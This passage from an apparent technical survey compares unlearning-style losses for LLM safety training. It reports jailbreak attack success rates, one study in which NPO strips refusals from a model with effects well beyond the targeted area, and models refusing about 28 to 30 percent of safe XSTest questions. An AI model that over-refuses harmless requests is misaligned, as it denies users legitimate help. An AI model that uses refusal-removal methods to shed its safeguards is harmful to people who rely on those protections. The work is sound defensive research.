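| DPO, small $\beta$ | 1 | 25 | 24.4 | 2 | 14 | 35.6 |
| Circuit Breaker | 1 | 19 | 10.0 | 3 | 7 | 5.2 |
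| Safe Unlearning | 5 | 26 | 7.2 | 4 | 15 | 29.6 |

Every method in the table also used the ordinary conversations or a similar retain term. Each method's MMLU accuracy stayed within about one point of the accuracy in the first row.

Refusal training did much worse here than in the DOOR experiments, which had four times as many harmful prompts, trained on harmful openings and reused attacks found on the original models. The NPO term could therefore add more. But DPO with a small $\beta$ was just as effective, so the benefit isn't specific to NPO. It seems to depend on how much training lowers the probability of harmful answers. On Llama, the perplexity of harmful answers to the unseen questions was 1.7 before safety training, 2.2 after DPO with a large $\beta$ and about 855,000 after DPO with a small one. After Safe Unlearning it was about 589,000, or an average log-probability of −13.3 per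 token. On TOFU, suppression this strong would clearly indicate that the model had forgotten too much.

None of these test questions had appeared in training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this spread of suppression to new topics a *ripple effect*. Harmful replies on different topics have similar internal representations in the model and often share stock phrases. After training, the opening "Here are some steps" became extremely unlikely in replies to harmful requests. But the probability of "Here" in reply to a question about business etiquette in Japan only fell from 0.934 to 0.928.

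For unlearning, such spread is usually a fault, since a model made to forget one author should still remember the others. For safety it is an advantage, as long as it does not reach harmless requests. The models still gave useful answers to 97 percent (Llama) and 99 percent (Mistral) of 100 harmless questions on topics related to the harmful ones, but Llama refused nearly 30 percent of the safe XSTest questions, whose wording is closer to that of harmful requests. The spread was also weaker for requests such as writing a persuasive article for a false claim, where two harmful replies may have little in common.

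### Other safety methods described as unlearning

Several later methods treat safety as unlearning but don't use NPO. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient ascent with a cut-off, and the dual-constrained erasure method of Li, Li and colleagues also uses gradient ascent in its safety test. Zhong and colleagues tested their optimizer DualOptim+ on safety with ordinary training on safe replies, because losses that only suppress answers don't teach a model to refuse. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to refuse and moves its internal representations of jailbreak prompts toward those of safe replies.

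| Method | What lowers the harmful answers | Refusals in training |
|---|---|---|
| DOOR, Safe Unlearning | NPO | Yes |
| Constrained knowledge unlearning | Gradient ascent with a cut-off | No |
| Dual-constrained erasure | Gradient ascent, filtered by two masks | No |
| DualOptim+ (safety test) | No separate term | Yes |
| JPU | No separate term | Yes |

If $\ell$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the harmful answers, constrained knowledge unlearning minimises

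$$\max(0,\;\lambda-\ell)$$

This loss has a floor at 0, like NPO's, but its push stays at full strength until $\ell$ reaches $\lambda$ and then stops completely. As printed, $\ell$ sums the loss over all the tokens of an answer, so almost any long answer would pass the chosen cut-off of 1.5 before training began. The code probably averages over tokens, which would also explain why cut-offs below 1 had no effect. If so, the push stops when the geometric mean of a harmful answer's token probabilities falls to about 0.22. The method also freezes 80 percent of the neurons in the layers it trains, choosing those that matter most for ordinary instructions.

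Li, Shi and colleagues compared their method, constrained knowledge unlearning, with Safe Unlearning on Llama 2 7B Chat. The GCG attack succeeded on 11.5 percent of 520 harmful questions before training, 4.4 percent after Safe Unlearning and 4.2 percent after constrained knowledge unlearning. The last two figures differ by a single question, and constrained knowledge unlearning had used the same 520 questions for training. A safety fine-tuning baseline did better than both, at 2.3 percent. No method protected the model well against an attack that varies how the model samples its replies and leaves out the system prompt. That attack succeeded 92 percent of the time on the original model, 73 percent after Safe Unlearning and 71 percent after constrained knowledge unlearning.

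Gradient ascent can make a model refuse more often even though the training data contain no refusals. In tests by Li, Li and colleagues, it raised the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct under jailbreaks from 79.6 to 86.9 percent. The squeezing effect may explain this, since a model with earlier safety training often has a refusal as its most likely alternative to a harmful answer.

These gains were partly lost when Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on part of the forget set. The refusal rate fell to 78.6 percent for gradient ascent and from 93.5 to 80.3 percent for constrained knowledge unlearning, but only from 93.9 to 91.7 percent for dual-constrained erasure. Dual-constrained erasure protects parameters that matter for general knowledge, and it also nearly freezes parameters that did not originally help produce the harmful answer. Without this second restriction, training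 can turn those parameters into suppressors that hide the answer, and later fine-tuning easily undoes the suppression. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, removing the restriction hardly changed the refusal rate at first (90.5 percent without it, 91.0 percent with it), but after fine-tuning the rate was 81.2 percent without it and 88.6 percent with it.

Over-refusal also occurs without any negative loss. Zhong and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 safety instructions and 20,000 ordinary ones with the DualOptim+ optimizer. The share of safe replies to harmful instructions rose from 46 to 97 percent, but the over-refusal rate on XSTest also rose, from 0.4 to 28 percent. Training with an ordinary optimizer gave nearly the same results.

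*JPU* reports less encouraging results for Safe Unlearning. Wang, Jian and colleagues assembled a large set of jailbreaks from six attack methods. Safe Unlearning reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 21.2 to 13.5 percent on Llama 2 7B, but only from 16.4 to 15.7 percent on Llama 3 8B. The JPU method reduced the rates to 4.4 and 12.2 percent, respectively. The original Llama 3 model already resisted most of these attacks, which left less room for improvement than in the tests by Zhang, Yang and colleagues.

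### The same loss can suppress refusals

NPO can make any kind of answer less likely, including refusals. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, studied its use to remove refusals in one area only, as a developer might do when a model refuses too much for a specialised purpose. The change spread to other areas. When they targeted a category labelled "safety", Mistral 7B's refusal rate in that category fell from 94 to 37 percent, but it also fell from 67 to 10 percent for cybersecurity requests and from 97 to 40 percent for requests involving bias. MMLU accuracy dropped by only about one point, so a test of general knowledge would have missed the change.

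This is the ripple effect in reverse, with refusals as the dispreferred answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers caused similar spread, so NPO is not the only cause. When Mushtaq and colleagues added a retain loss on refusals from the other areas, the refusal rate for cybersecurity recovered fully, but the rate for bias reached only 57 percent. They describe the result as emergent misalignment, harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the area of training. However, their main tests count refusals, which shows that the models lost safeguards but not that they became malicious in general.

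### Why NPO did better on TOFU than in D2O's ablation

NPO was among the best methods on TOFU, yet D2O without its anchors, which is essentially NPO, achieved only about 40 percent of the full method's reduction in harmfulness. Tuning may be part of the reason. Halving $\beta$ in full D2O improved its harmfulness score by more than half the gap between the versions with and without anchors. In experiments by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, $\beta$ also determined whether DPO gave weak or strong protection. If Duan and colleagues reused the full method's constants for the version without anchors, better ones might have narrowed the gap. But constants that let the gradient fade later would also have moved the loss closer to gradient ascent, with no retain loss to limit the damage.

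Safety training also has a different goal from unlearning, because a model that replaces one harmful answer with another still fails a safety test. Alpaca-7B, the model in D2O's ablation, often complied with harmful requests, so the probability taken from one harmful answer could easily go to another. Llama 3 8B Instruct was more likely to refuse instead. This probably explains some of the remaining harmfulness, but it can't explain why Llama 3.1 and Mistral gave nonsense replies after NPO without refusals, since such replies would be a failure in unlearning too.

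The stabilisers used alongside NPO explain more of the difference in its results. NPO needed a retain loss to do well on the larger TOFU tasks, and D2O's ablation did not use one. In Safe Unlearning, NPO gave strong protection when it was combined with refusals and a retain loss.

A retain loss alone also helps less with safety than it does on TOFU. TOFU's retained answers have the same format as the forgotten ones, but the ordinary conversations retained in safety training contain no replies to harmful requests. Safe Unlearning and DOOR add such replies in the form of refusals, and D2O adds them as anchors.
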